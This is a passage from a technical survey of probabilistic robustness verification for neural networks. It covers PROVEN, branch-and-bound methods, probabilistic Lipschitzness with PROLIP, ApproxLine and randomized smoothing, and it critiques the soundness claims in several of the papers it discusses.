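Now suppose that the coordinates of z are independent, symmetric around zero and between −r and r. The term for coordinate i then lies between −r|Aᵢ| and r|Aᵢ|, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

P( μ + A·z ≤ 0 ) ≤ exp( −μ² / (2r²‖A‖₂²) ).

Setting the right side equal to p and solving for r gives the probabilistic radius

r = μ / ( ‖A‖₂ √(2 ln(1/p)) ).

The previous section's bound for such noise has the dimension d in its denominator because L alone gives the same limit for every coordinate. Here each coordinate has its own limit, and the squares of these limits add up to r²‖A‖₂².

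For a fixed linear bound, the probabilistic radius is ‖A‖₁ / (‖A‖₂√(2 ln(1/p))) times the worst-case radius. With 3,072 equal coefficients, ‖A‖₁/‖A‖₂ is √3,072, or about 55. At p = 10⁻⁴, √(2 ln(1/p)) is about 4.3, so the probabilistic radius could be about 13 times the worst-case radius. The gain shrinks as fewer coordinates share the weight. With equal weights on fewer than about 18 coordinates at the same p, Hoeffding's inequality gives a smaller radius than the worst-case formula, so the worst-case radius is the better one to use.

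The calculation takes little time once a worst-case verifier has produced A and μ, and Weng and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop. They call 1 − p the "confidence", but it is a probability over perturbations, and the bound involves no random samples. Their theorem covers one rival class at a time. A guarantee against all nine rivals on a ten-class problem requires dividing p among them, which at p = 10⁻⁴ reduces the radius by about 10% if the linear bounds are equally good for every rival.

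### Why the measured gains are smaller

The table shows some of the measured ℓ∞ radii, each averaged over ten test images. The "fixed" rows use Fast-Lin, which gives a ReLU's upper and lower lines the same slope. The "adaptive" rows use CROWN, which chooses the lower line's slope for each ReLU.

| Network (layers × neurons) | Lower line | Worst case | p = 10⁻⁴ | p = 0.95 | Gain at p = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
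| MNIST, 2 × 20 | Adaptive | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 0.05307 | 78.9% |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | Adaptive | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | Adaptive | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 0.00265 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | Adaptive | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | Fixed | 0.00183 | 0.00186 | 0.00186 | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | Fixed | 0.00189 | 0.00192 | 0.00193 | 1.6% |

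The largest gain is 78.9%, on the smallest network, and the gains on CIFAR-10 are far below a factor of 13. Unequal coefficients may explain part of the shortfall, but the results for p = 0.95 suggest another cause. If A and μ were fixed, raising the permitted failure probability from 10⁻⁴ to 0.95 would multiply the radius by about 13, whatever the coefficients. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, the radius grew by only 0.4%.

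The verifier has to recompute A and μ for each radius. A larger ball widens the range of inputs to every ReLU, which increases the gap between each pair of bounding lines and lowers μ. On CIFAR-10, μ seems to reach zero at a radius of about 0.00265. Beyond that, the linear bound is negative even at the clean image, and the formula gives only p ≤ 1.

As a constructed example, let the margin be 1 minus the average of |zᵢ| over 3,072 coordinates, with each absolute value computed by two ReLUs as before. In a ball of radius r, the upper lines of the two ReLUs are (zᵢ + r)/2 and (−zᵢ + r)/2, which sum to r. The linear lower bound on the margin is therefore the constant 1 − r, and the certified radius is 1 for every value of p. Under uniform noise the average of |zᵢ| is close to r/2, so the prediction actually stays the same for at least 99.99% of draws up to a radius of about 1.9. The entire gap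 between the two radii arises because the relaxation allows every coordinate to take its worst value at once.

Better relaxations therefore improve the probabilistic bound more than the worst-case bound. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, replacing fixed lines with adaptive ones increased the worst-case radius by 25% and the probabilistic radius at p = 10⁻⁴ by 42%.

### Gaussian noise leaves the ball

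If the noise is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, then A·z is also Gaussian, with variance AΣAᵀ, so the probability that the linear bound fails has an exact formula. Unlike the Lipschitz bound of the previous section, this formula doesn't require estimating the mean margin by sampling. However, the linear bound holds only inside the ball, and Gaussian noise can fall outside it.

The preprint of *PROVEN* handles this with the three-sigma rule, choosing σ = r/3 or less so that 99.7% of the distribution lies within the ball. But the rule applies to a single coordinate. With σ = r/3 and independent noise, the probability that all d coordinates stay within r is 0.9973^d, which is about 12% for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and about 0.02% for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The 99.7% figure would hold for a whole image only if all the pixels moved together, as in a brightness shift.

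The linear bound does not cover draws outside the ball, so the Gaussian guarantee in the preprint does not follow as stated. The results in the table above concern bounded noise and are unaffected. To repair the guarantee, the tester can set σ = r/5.5, so that a noisy CIFAR-10 image leaves the ball with probability of about 10⁻⁴, and add this probability to the bound on p. The certified noise level is then a little over half of what the three-sigma rule would allow.

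### Splitting until the bounds meet

A failed linear bound doesn't show that the network is fragile. Branch and bound, a standard technique in worst-case verification, removes the looseness by dividing the problem into cases. The probabilistic version determines whether the prediction survives with at least a required probability, for example 95%:

1. Start with one region that contains all the noise, or all but a small known share.
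2. Compute linear lower and upper bounds on the margin over the region.
3. Use them to find a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a draw falls in the region and leaves the prediction unchanged.
4. Add up the lower bounds of all current regions, and do the same for the upper bounds. Accept if the lower total reaches the required probability, and reject if the upper total is below it.
5. Otherwise, split one of the undecided regions in two and repeat from step 2 for the new regions.

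Suppose a network has a single input z, uniform between −1.25 and 1.25, and its margin is 1 − |z|, with |z| computed as ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The prediction is unchanged when |z| < 1, so the true probability is 0.8. Over the whole range, the linear lower bound on the margin is the constant −0.25 and the upper bound can be the constant 1, which shows only that the probability is between 0 and 1. Splitting at z = 0 fixes both ReLUs in each half, so the margin is exactly 1 − z for positive z and 1 + z for negative z. Each half then contributes 0.4 to both the lower and upper probability bounds, making both equal to 0.8.

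Splitting the input and splitting a ReLU are equivalent in this example, but they differ greatly in a large network. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks Using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) splits the input space into smaller regions. This suits networks with a handful of inputs, but halving every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image once would produce 2³⁰⁷² regions.

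*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the ReLUs instead. Each split divides the random inputs into those that turn a chosen ReLU on and those that turn it off. Once every uncertain ReLU in a region has a fixed state, the network is linear there and the upper and lower bounds coincide. Since the number of ReLUs is finite, the procedure always ends with the right answer if it can calculate the probabilities exactly. But the number of regions can double with every uncertain ReLU, so the method is practical only if it reaches a decision after relatively few splits.

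The order of the splits matters too. The value entering a ReLU in the first layer is an exact linear function of the input, so the verifier can describe the split exactly. In a deeper layer, that value depends on earlier ReLUs that may still be uncertain, and the verifier has only linear bounds on it. Some draws could therefore fall on either side of the split, and their probability adds to the gap between the totals. One version of BaB-prob avoids this by splitting ReLUs layer by layer, in order. A second version estimates which split will improve the bound most and skips a ReLU if too many draws could fall on either side. The first version does better on fully connected networks, and the second does better on convolutional ones, where a single layer can contain tens of thousands of ReLUs.

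### Sizes and success rates

Wang and Tsiotras compared these methods by setting the required probability at 95% and allowing 120 seconds per problem on one graphics card. For the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, they drew 30 correctly classified training images per network and tested each against one random rival class. The table gives the share of problems each method decided, with the better version of BaB-prob in each row. The last two rows come from a verification competition.

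| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | Boetius et al. | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| CIFAR-100, medium-sized | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

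Splitting on ReLUs solved more of the image problems than splitting the input, but splitting the input was clearly better for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. PROVEN took well under a second per problem, so it makes sense to run it first and split only when it fails.

The image tests used Gaussian noise so small that 99.7% of draws fell within a ball of radius 0.02 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. If these are Euclidean balls and pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ was about 0.0007 per pixel for MNIST and 0.0002 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 value is less than a twentieth of the gap between adjacent levels on a 256-level colour scale, and less than 1/500 of the σ = 0.1 in the running example.

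Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas proposed a semidefinite program for the same problem in 2019. Like LipSDP, it replaces the activation functions with quadratic constraints. It is sound but may fail to prove a true statement. In the comparison by Wang and Tsiotras, it ran out of memory on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 network and reached the time limit on every ACAS Xu problem. Even on two toy networks, one with two layers of ten neurons, it confirmed none of the 49 true statements. The constraints describe each neuron well, but the approach scales no better here than it did for Lipschitz constants.

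### Whether the answer is certain

Branch and bound can in principle give a bound on p that holds with certainty, which sampling can't. In practice, the probabilities in step 3 are hard to calculate when the noise has many dimensions and the region has many constraints. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimated each one from 100,000 random draws. They report confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems they decided. Their calculation uses estimated variances and makes no correction for stopping as soon as an estimate crosses the threshold, so these figures are approximate.

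Because the verifier itself uses sampling, the splitting may add little when the threshold is 5%. By the zero-failure rule, about 180 runs of the network without a failure show with 99.99% confidence that p is below 5%, and these runs take a fraction of a second. Plain sampling needs many more runs if the true p is close to 5%, but it still seems the better choice at this threshold unless the verifier can calculate its probabilities exactly.

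Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space into boxes aligned with the Gaussian noise, so they can calculate the probability of each box exactly as a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities. CROWN then checks whether each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Safe boxes raise the lower bound on the probability of safety, and unsafe boxes reduce the upper bound. The method then subdivides the most probable undecided box.

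The main contribution is how the algorithm chooses its cuts. It samples points in a box, giving priority to those whose outputs are close to the safety threshold, and fits a regression tree to them instead of halving the box along its longest side. The tree's cuts tend to follow the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, which leaves large boxes on either side. Because the samples only guide the cuts, an unlucky sample wastes time but cannot make the bounds wrong.

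The method handles only small inputs. Li and colleagues tested nine ACAS Xu networks on a property that forbids a particular advisory. The method took 47 to 386 seconds and produced intervals for the probability of safety that were 0.015 to 0.076 wide. ProbStar, an earlier method for ReLU networks, took 145 to 747 seconds and produced intervals 0.046 to 0.120 wide. However, ProbStar had the tighter upper bound on eight of the nine networks, so combining the two intervals would be better than using either alone. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and 100 ReLUs, the new method's intervals were 0.079 to 0.65 wide, and the widest is close to vacuous.

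A basic version of branch and bound, which halves the longest side of a box, failed to finish within two hours on any of the nine ACAS Xu networks. The 92% success rate for Boetius and colleagues in the table is for a different task. Their method had to compare a probability with 95%, which can end early, while this test required every undecided box to have a probability of at most 10⁻⁵. The time-outs are therefore weak evidence against their full method.

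The best ACAS Xu interval shows that the property fails with probability at most 1.5%. Sampling about 450 inputs without finding a failure would give the same bound with 99.9% confidence. The extra computation makes the bound certain, apart from rounding errors, but none of these results comes close to the failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶ that sampling can establish.

### Tightening the relaxation with samples

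Linear bounds become loose because the verifier overestimates the range of values entering each ReLU. Marzari and colleagues replace that range with the smallest and largest values seen when they run random points from the ball through the network, and then apply linear relaxation. In their small example, sampling 10,000 points raises the lower bound on the output from −42 to −34.4, close to the true minimum of −33.0. They report certified radii up to 3.62 times those of worst-case verifiers and up to 3.31 times those of earlier probabilistic methods.

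A sampled range always lies inside the true range, so the lines built from it may fail to enclose a ReLU over the true range. Soundness is then only probabilistic, and the paper gives two guarantees for it.

The weaker one uses a result by Wilks on tolerance limits. With confidence 1 − δ, the final linear bound holds for at least a share R of the points in the ball. To cover a whole network, the method must divide both δ and the excluded share among all the neurons. For 10,000 neurons, R = 0.999 and 99% confidence, the paper's formula requires about 138 million points per neuron. The zero-failure rule needs about 4,600 runs to establish the same final claim directly, that at most one in 1,000 uniformly drawn perturbations changes the prediction.

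The formula also appears to overstate the confidence slightly, though this is easy to correct. It gives the confidence for a limit on one side of a sample, but the method uses both the minimum and the maximum. For a single neuron with R = 0.999, 4,600 points give about 94% confidence instead of the 99% calculated from the formula, and reaching 99% takes about 6,600.

The stronger guarantee is meant to cover every point in the ball at a stated confidence. It widens each sampled range by a correction that extreme value theory derives from the gaps between the most extreme samples. Like CLEVER, it assumes that the sample shows how the values behave near their true limit, an assumption that is doubtful for images. For example, if a neuron weights 3,072 inputs equally and ‖A‖₂ = 1, its value can change by up to 55r in an ℓ∞ ball of radius r. Among 10,000 uniform draws, the largest change is typically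 about 2.2r, so the correction has to account for the other 96% of the range.

In theory, a Lipschitz constant L for the neuron's value could close this gap. Marzari and colleagues use one to bound the probability that the sampled minimum exceeds the true minimum by more than Δ. But the number of samples needed grows like (L/Δ)ᵈ, which makes the method impractical for images, as is covering the region with balls.

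The enlarged radii are therefore best read as claims about random perturbations, not about an attacker's.

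## Probabilistic Lipschitzness over a model of the inputs

The bounds in the previous sections mostly concern noise around a single input. Probabilistic Lipschitzness, which Mangal and colleagues proposed in 2019, covers the whole input distribution. It requires the Lipschitz inequality to hold for most pairs of similar inputs that the network could realistically receive. Proving that it holds requires a model of those inputs, and the main attempt at a proof bounded only very small parts of such a model.

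### The property

Let f(x) be the network's vector of outputs and D the distribution of its inputs. The network is probabilistically Lipschitz if

P( ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − p,

where x and x′ are independent random draws from D.

Both x and x′ are realistic inputs. If x is a handwritten 7, x′ might be another 7 with a slightly different slant, rather than x with Gaussian noise added. The condition ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r limits the claim to similar inputs.

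The user chooses k, the steepest slope they will accept, while the network determines L. If L is at most k, the property holds with p = 0. Otherwise, p is the share of close pairs that may violate the inequality. Setting p = 0 and letting r be infinite gives the ordinary Lipschitz property, at least over the inputs D can produce.

The closeness condition makes the probability hard to estimate, because two independent draws are rarely close. Suppose D were a standard Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions. Two draws would typically be about 14 apart, and the chance that they lie within 1.0 of each other would be about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁵, so plain sampling would in practice never produce such a pair.

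The condition also gives more weight to inputs that have many close neighbours. Suppose half of all inputs are of type A and half of type B, and inputs of different types are never close. If one in 1,000 pairs of type A is close but one in ten pairs of type B is, then 99% of all close pairs are of type B. A network could violate the inequality for every close pair of type A and still satisfy the property with p = 0.01, even though type A makes up half its inputs.

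### The check proposed in 2019

Most verification tools analyze one run of a program, but the Lipschitz inequality compares two. Mangal and colleagues therefore proposed the following check:

1. Build a product network from two copies of f side by side. It takes the pair (x, x′) as one input and returns both outputs.
2. Start from the outputs that violate the inequality and work backwards through the layers, using abstract interpretation. This technique replaces a complicated set with a simpler one that contains it. The result is a collection of polyhedra that together contain every violating pair, and usually some harmless pairs too.
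3. Draw pairs from each polyhedron, discard those more than r apart, and test whether the rest violate the inequality. Weight the results by the size of the polyhedron and by D, and add them up.

Step 3 is importance sampling, so its result is an estimate of the failure probability, not a bound.

The algorithm compares the total directly with p, which seems to leave out a division. A conditional probability requires dividing the total by the probability that a random pair is close. Without that step, almost any network would pass when close pairs are rare.

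The 2019 paper included no implementation, and the follow-up paper reports that the researchers never built one. It explains that the number of polyhedra needed to describe a violation grows exponentially with the number of outputs, and grows further as the analysis moves back through the layers.

### How PROLIP works

In 2020, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues replaced this plan in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* with PROLIP, an algorithm that involves no sampling. It takes D from a generative model, a network g that turns random numbers into realistic inputs. This is commonly the generator of a generative adversarial network or the decoder of a variational autoencoder. To draw an image, one samples a latent vector z from a standard Gaussian distribution and computes x = g(z). The classifier then computes f(x).

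The user gives PROLIP a box in the latent space, meaning a range for each coordinate of z. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It passes the box through the generator with interval arithmetic. This gives a range for each pixel, and so a box that contains every image the generator can produce from the latent box.
2. It computes a lower and an upper limit for each entry of the classifier's Jacobian over that image box, much as Fast-Lip does.
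3. It replaces each entry by the largest absolute value within its limits and takes the operator norm of the resulting matrix. This norm is an upper bound on the classifier's Lipschitz constant over the image box.
4. It computes the diagonal of the image box, which is the greatest possible distance between two images in it.
5. It computes the probability that two independent latent vectors both fall in the latent box. This is the square of the box's Gaussian mass, and the mass itself is a product of one-dimensional probabilities.

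The latent regions are boxes because of step 5. Computing the Gaussian mass of a general convex region is hard without randomized algorithms.

If a latent box has mass q and step 3 returns the bound K, the soundness theorem guarantees that, with probability at least q², a random pair has both latent vectors in the box and satisfies the Lipschitz inequality with constant K. The two draws are independent, so both fall in the box with probability q². Their images then lie in the image box, where K is a valid constant. The result needs no confidence level because it involves no random samples. The theorem covers only one box and has no closeness condition, so a proof of the full property has to combine many boxes.

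### What the experiment measured

Mangal and colleagues ran PROLIP on three combinations of a generator and a classifier, one for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. The MNIST classifier had three fully connected layers. The small CIFAR-10 classifier had two convolutional and three fully connected layers, and the large one had seven convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Each generator had a latent space of 100 dimensions. For each combination, they picked five random latent vectors and placed boxes of three sizes around each, making 15 boxes. The table gives the upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant.

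| Half-width of latent box | MNIST | Small CIFAR-10 | Large CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 10.7 to 17.5 | 1.8 × 10⁵ to 3.3 × 10⁵ | 5.3 × 10¹⁴ to 6.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.001 | 115.4 | 4.2 × 10⁵ | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.1 | 115.4 | 4.2 × 10⁵ | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ |

The two larger sizes give the same bound at every location. Mangal and colleagues explain that the pixel ranges from step 1 already cover the entire input space of the classifier, so these are bounds on the global constant. A latent box of half-width 0.001 is so small that the images it produces probably look almost identical. But interval arithmetic does not track how the pixels vary together, so the ranges widen at every layer of the generator until they include every possible image.

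The global bound of 115.4 proves that the MNIST classifier satisfies the property for any k of at least 115.4, with p = 0, whatever the generator. Assuming Euclidean distance, a margin of 10 would then give a certified radius of 0.06. The same margin would give a radius of 0.00002 for the small CIFAR-10 classifier, far less than a one-level change to one pixel, and about 10⁻¹⁴ for the large classifier.

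The researchers designed the experiment to measure running time and did not attempt a complete proof. On MNIST and the small CIFAR-10 network, larger boxes took longer because they left more ReLUs undecided. On the large network, the convolutional layers took so long that box size made no visible difference. The implementation wrote out each convolution as a full matrix, the largest with 131,072 rows and columns, or about 17 billion entries. Most entries are zero, so sparse storage would help, as would running the multiplications on a graphics card.

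### Why the search for a proof cannot finish

The paper also sketches a search that would use PROLIP to prove the full property. An "agent" chooses latent boxes one at a time. If the diagonal of the image box is at most r, the search adds the box's pair probability q² to a running total for closeness. If the Lipschitz bound is also at most k, it adds q² to a second running total for proven pairs. The search succeeds when the proven total reaches 1 − p. The paper leaves how to choose the boxes as an open problem, but two obstacles would remain however they were chosen.

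One obstacle is that boxes in 100 dimensions contain almost no probability. A standard Gaussian coordinate falls between −0.1 and 0.1 with probability 0.08, so a box of half-width 0.1 has a probability of at most about 0.08¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹¹⁰, even at the centre of the distribution. The randomly placed boxes of this size in the experiment would typically have a probability of about 10⁻¹³². The boxes of half-width 0.00001, the only ones small enough to give a local bound, have a probability of at most 10⁻⁵¹⁰ each. The problem is much milder for the five- and nine-input networks that Li and colleagues tested.

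The other obstacle would remain even if the boxes were easy to analyze. The search counts a pair only when both latent vectors fall in the same box. For disjoint boxes with masses q₁, q₂ and so on, the proven total is therefore at most

q₁² + q₂² + … ≤ (largest qᵢ) × (q₁ + q₂ + …) ≤ largest qᵢ.

Dividing the latent space into 1,000 boxes of equal mass and proving the property in every box gives a total of only 0.001. To reach 0.9, a single box has to hold about 95% of the mass. In 100 dimensions, that box needs a half-width of about 3.5, 3,500 times the half-width at which the pixel ranges already covered every possible value.

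This large box would also have to pass the closeness test, so 95% of the generator's images would have to lie within r of each other. With 784 pixels scaled from −1 to 1, the diagonal of the whole image space is 56. The stopping rule therefore cannot succeed for any useful r unless the generator makes nearly the same image every time.

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too strict. If only 20% of random pairs are close, the proven total can never reach 0.9, even if every close pair satisfies the inequality. Their sketch also tracks the ratio of the proven total to the closeness total. Stopping when this ratio reaches 1 − p would be unsound, because the closeness total includes only the close pairs found so far, so the ratio can overestimate the conditional probability in the definition. After a single successful box the ratio is 1, however small the box. If 20% of pairs are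 close and the search has found and proven pairs with a total probability of 1%, the ratio is 1, but the true conditional probability could be as low as 5%.

A sound version would divide by an *upper* bound on the probability that a random pair is close. It would still leave out close pairs that fall in different boxes, and in high dimensions almost all of them do. For example, if the generator preserves distances and a 100-dimensional latent space is divided into cubes of diagonal r, the ball of radius r around a point has about 2 × 10⁶⁰ times the volume of a cube, so only about one close pair in 2 × 10⁶⁰ shares a cube. A workable search would have to analyze pairs of neighbouring boxes together, and each box has an enormous number of neighbours.

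A tester who can accept a statistical answer can use an easier method, although it changes the property slightly. The tester draws z, adds a small random change to get z′, and compares f(g(z)) with f(g(z′)). By the zero-failure rule, if 69,000 such pairs contain no violation, the tester can be 99.9% confident that fewer than one pair in 10,000 violates the inequality. This method also weights each input by its probability under the model, rather than giving more weight to inputs with many neighbours.

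### What the property adds and leaves out

A proof of probabilistic Lipschitzness would cover inputs that nobody selected in advance, without counting violations between images that never occur. A worst-case verifier has to count those violations. For example, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats global robustness as a relation between two runs of the network over an entire box of inputs, with no probability distribution over the box, so meaningless images count as much as real ones.

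The property limits changes in the scores, not changes of class. A small change can still alter the prediction if the margin is small. To get a guarantee about predictions, one can add the probability of a small margin. If a close pair satisfies the inequality and g(x) > √2·k·r, where g(x) is now the margin, both inputs receive the same class. So, for a random close pair,

P( prediction changes ) ≤ p + P( g(x) ≤ √2·k·r ).

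For k = 115.4 and r = 0.1, the margin has to exceed 16.3.

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* handles class changes directly, using a confidence threshold. With a three-hour limit, its upper and lower bounds on this threshold differed by 1.9 on average, compared with 154.7 for an existing verifier. Its guarantee is worst-case and needs no generator.

A proof over generated inputs also depends on how well the generator matches reality, and conditioning on closeness magnifies any error. Suppose that one random pair in 1,000 is close and that the probabilities of events under the generator differ from the real ones by up to 0.0001. The probability of an event involving two independent draws can then differ by up to 0.0002, which is 20% of the probability that a pair is close. Even if p = 0 is proved for generated images, the failure probability for real ones could therefore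 be 20%.

According to *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), a good input distribution should concentrate on inputs that are meaningful to people, rarely cross the true boundaries between classes, and be easy to sample. A uniform distribution over all images fails the first requirement.

The generators that PROLIP uses don't work well at the true boundaries between classes. A continuous generator with a Gaussian latent space can turn a 4 into a 9 gradually, producing images halfway between the two. The correct class changes somewhere along this path, so a good classifier's scores have to change there too. The 2024 paper instead uses a probabilistic program, a hierarchy of random variables that takes the class as an input and generates examples of that class, so it doesn't need a continuous path between classes.

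*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) also uses probabilistic Lipschitzness, to study whether similar inputs receive similar explanations for their predictions. One theorem covers a method that scores each feature by the average prediction when that feature stays visible and a random selection of the others is hidden. If the classifier has Lipschitz constant L, each feature's score differs between two inputs by at most L times the distance between them. In the Euclidean norm, the Lipschitz constant for the whole explanation is at most L√d for d features, or 28L for a 784-pixel MNIST image.

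### Following a line through the generator

Analyzing a line in the latent space takes much less computation than analyzing a box. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image as latent vectors and considered every point on the line between them. The generator turns this line into images of a head that gradually turns from one direction to the other. Their verifier, ApproxLine, computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the share of these images that a classifier assigns to a given class, such as "bald".

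A ReLU layer turns a line segment into a chain of shorter segments, because the slope changes wherever a unit switches on or off. ApproxLine gives each segment its share of the probability. The number of segments could grow exponentially with depth, so ApproxLine replaces groups of short, neighbouring segments with a box that contains them and gives the box their total probability. After the last layer, the lower bound is the total probability of the segments and boxes that lie entirely within the class, and the upper bound also includes those that lie partly within it.

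In a small example from the paper, a chain of four segments becomes six after one ReLU layer. The verifier merges five of them into a box with probability 0.6, and the last segment keeps the remaining 0.4. The box lies entirely within the class but the segment only partly, so the probability of the class is between 0.6 and 1. Because the points on the segment are uniformly distributed, the verifier can also calculate the exact share of the segment that lies in the class.

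Mirman and colleagues argue that linear relaxations such as PROVEN's can't handle this problem. Any convex set that contains both end images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which shows two overlapping faces instead of a head. PROLIP's image boxes have the same weakness.

ApproxLine handled networks with nearly 100,000 neurons, but its guarantee is much narrower than probabilistic Lipschitzness because it covers only a single line, which has zero probability under a 100-dimensional Gaussian distribution. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) makes such lines more useful by lightly retraining the generator so that different directions in the latent space correspond to different kinds of change in the image. A user can then certify a classifier against one kind of change, up to a chosen size.

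### Probabilistic abstract interpretation

Mirman and colleagues believed ApproxLine was the first use of probabilistic abstract interpretation for neural networks. Ordinary abstract interpretation passes a set of possible values through a program, while the probabilistic kind passes a distribution or a set of distributions. The term covers both sound methods like ApproxLine and methods that only approximate the average case.

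Zhang and Wiklicky (2024) analyze the average case in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*. They divide the possible inputs into cells and keep only the probability of each cell. To apply a layer, they spread each cell's probability evenly over its points, move the points through the layer, and add up the probabilities in the new cells. They describe this kind of analysis as "not safe", meaning its results are not bounds.

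The error can be large. Suppose two inputs take whole-number values from −3 to 3, and the cells record only whether each is negative, zero or positive. If the inputs are always 3 and −1, their sum is always positive. But the analysis uses only their signs, so it treats all nine pairs with those signs as equally likely and gives the sum a one-in-three chance of being positive.

Zhang and Wiklicky's main experiment used an MNIST classifier with about 890,000 weights. They divided each image into 16 blocks and made every block either fully dark or fully bright, which leaves 65,536 possible images. The analysis showed, for example, that a bright top-left corner makes the network more likely to answer 3. This reveals something about what the network responds to, but 16-block images are very different from handwriting. They acknowledge that they have not solved the problem of high dimensions.

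In *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026), Zhang and Wiklicky replaced the grid with fitted curves or with clusters of similar inputs. They illustrated both methods on single layers with one or two inputs and left real networks to future work. The method for fitted curves also requires inverting each layer, which is impossible for a ReLU because it maps every negative value to zero.

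*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) addresses the problem of an inaccurate input model with a sound method that does not require an exact input distribution. For each input, the user gives a set of intervals and a lower and upper limit on the probability of each. These limits can tighten one another. For example, suppose an input is always in one of two intervals, with probability 0.6 to 0.8 for the first and 0.1 to 0.3 for the second. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the ranges narrow to 0.7–0.8 and 0.2–0.3.

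The user also gives limits on how the inputs depend on each other, in the form of an imprecise copula. A copula describes the dependence between variables separately from their individual distributions, and an imprecise copula gives a range of possible dependences. For example, if two sensors each give a faulty reading 10% of the time, both are faulty 1% of the time if they are independent, but this could be anywhere from 0% to 10% if nothing is known about their dependence.

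The method passes these limits through every layer and returns lower and upper bounds on the probability that the output is safe. The bounds hold for every input distribution that fits the user's description, so the user does not need to know the true distribution exactly, only that it fits. They apply to single inputs, so they do not prove probabilistic Lipschitzness, which concerns pairs of inputs. The basic step for adding inputs together creates a cell for every combination of intervals, so ten intervals per input produce 100,000 cells for five inputs and 10⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image.

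## Randomized smoothing and its worst-case radius

A Lipschitz constant can be used to bound how often random noise changes a prediction. Randomized smoothing does the reverse. It measures how a network classifies noisy copies of an input and derives a Lipschitz constant from the result, which then gives a worst-case radius. The method doesn't analyze the network's weights, so it works for networks far too large for most verifiers. However, the certificate applies to a smoothed version of the network, and each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network.

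### A majority vote under noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, construct a smoothed classifier from any classifier, called the base network. The smoothed classifier assigns an input x the class that the base network is most likely to predict for x + z, where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proposed this construction and used differential privacy to derive a radius. Cohen and colleagues proved a larger radius and showed that it is the best possible.

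The method estimates the class probabilities by sampling. To certify an input:

1. Run the base network on a few noisy copies, for example 100, and call the most frequent class A.
2. Run it on many new noisy copies, for example 100,000, and count how many it assigns to class A.
3. From this count, compute an exact binomial lower bound p_A on the probability of class A, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. If p_A is above 1/2, return class A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Otherwise, abstain.

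Step 2 needs new samples because the samples that selected class A tend to overstate its probability.

### Where the radius comes from

Cohen and colleagues derived the radius from a result in hypothesis testing. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof based on a Lipschitz constant.

Let h(x) be the probability that the base network assigns a noisy copy of x to class A. Moving x a short distance in some direction makes the noisy copies that lie further in that direction more likely and the others less likely. For a given value of h, h therefore changes fastest if class A consists of exactly the copies that lie furthest in that direction. The boundary of class A is then flat, as in a linear classifier, and h changes at a rate of φ(Φ⁻¹(h))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density.

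The slope of Φ⁻¹ at h is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(h)). By the chain rule, the two factors cancel, so Φ⁻¹(h(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for every base network.

Class A keeps its majority as long as h is above 1/2, which means that Φ⁻¹(h) is positive. This value is at least Φ⁻¹(p_A) at the original input, and a perturbation of length r lowers it by at most r/σ. The prediction therefore cannot change if

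r < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this a black-box property because the certificate depends on the base network only through p_A. The radius is also tight, since for any longer perturbation there is a linear base classifier with the same p_A whose top class loses its majority.

The probability h also has an ordinary Lipschitz constant, 1/(σ√(2π)), but the radius derived from it cannot exceed about 1.25σ, even if the classifier assigns every noisy copy the same class. Applying Φ⁻¹ to h before deriving the radius removes this limit.

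### Why more samples add little

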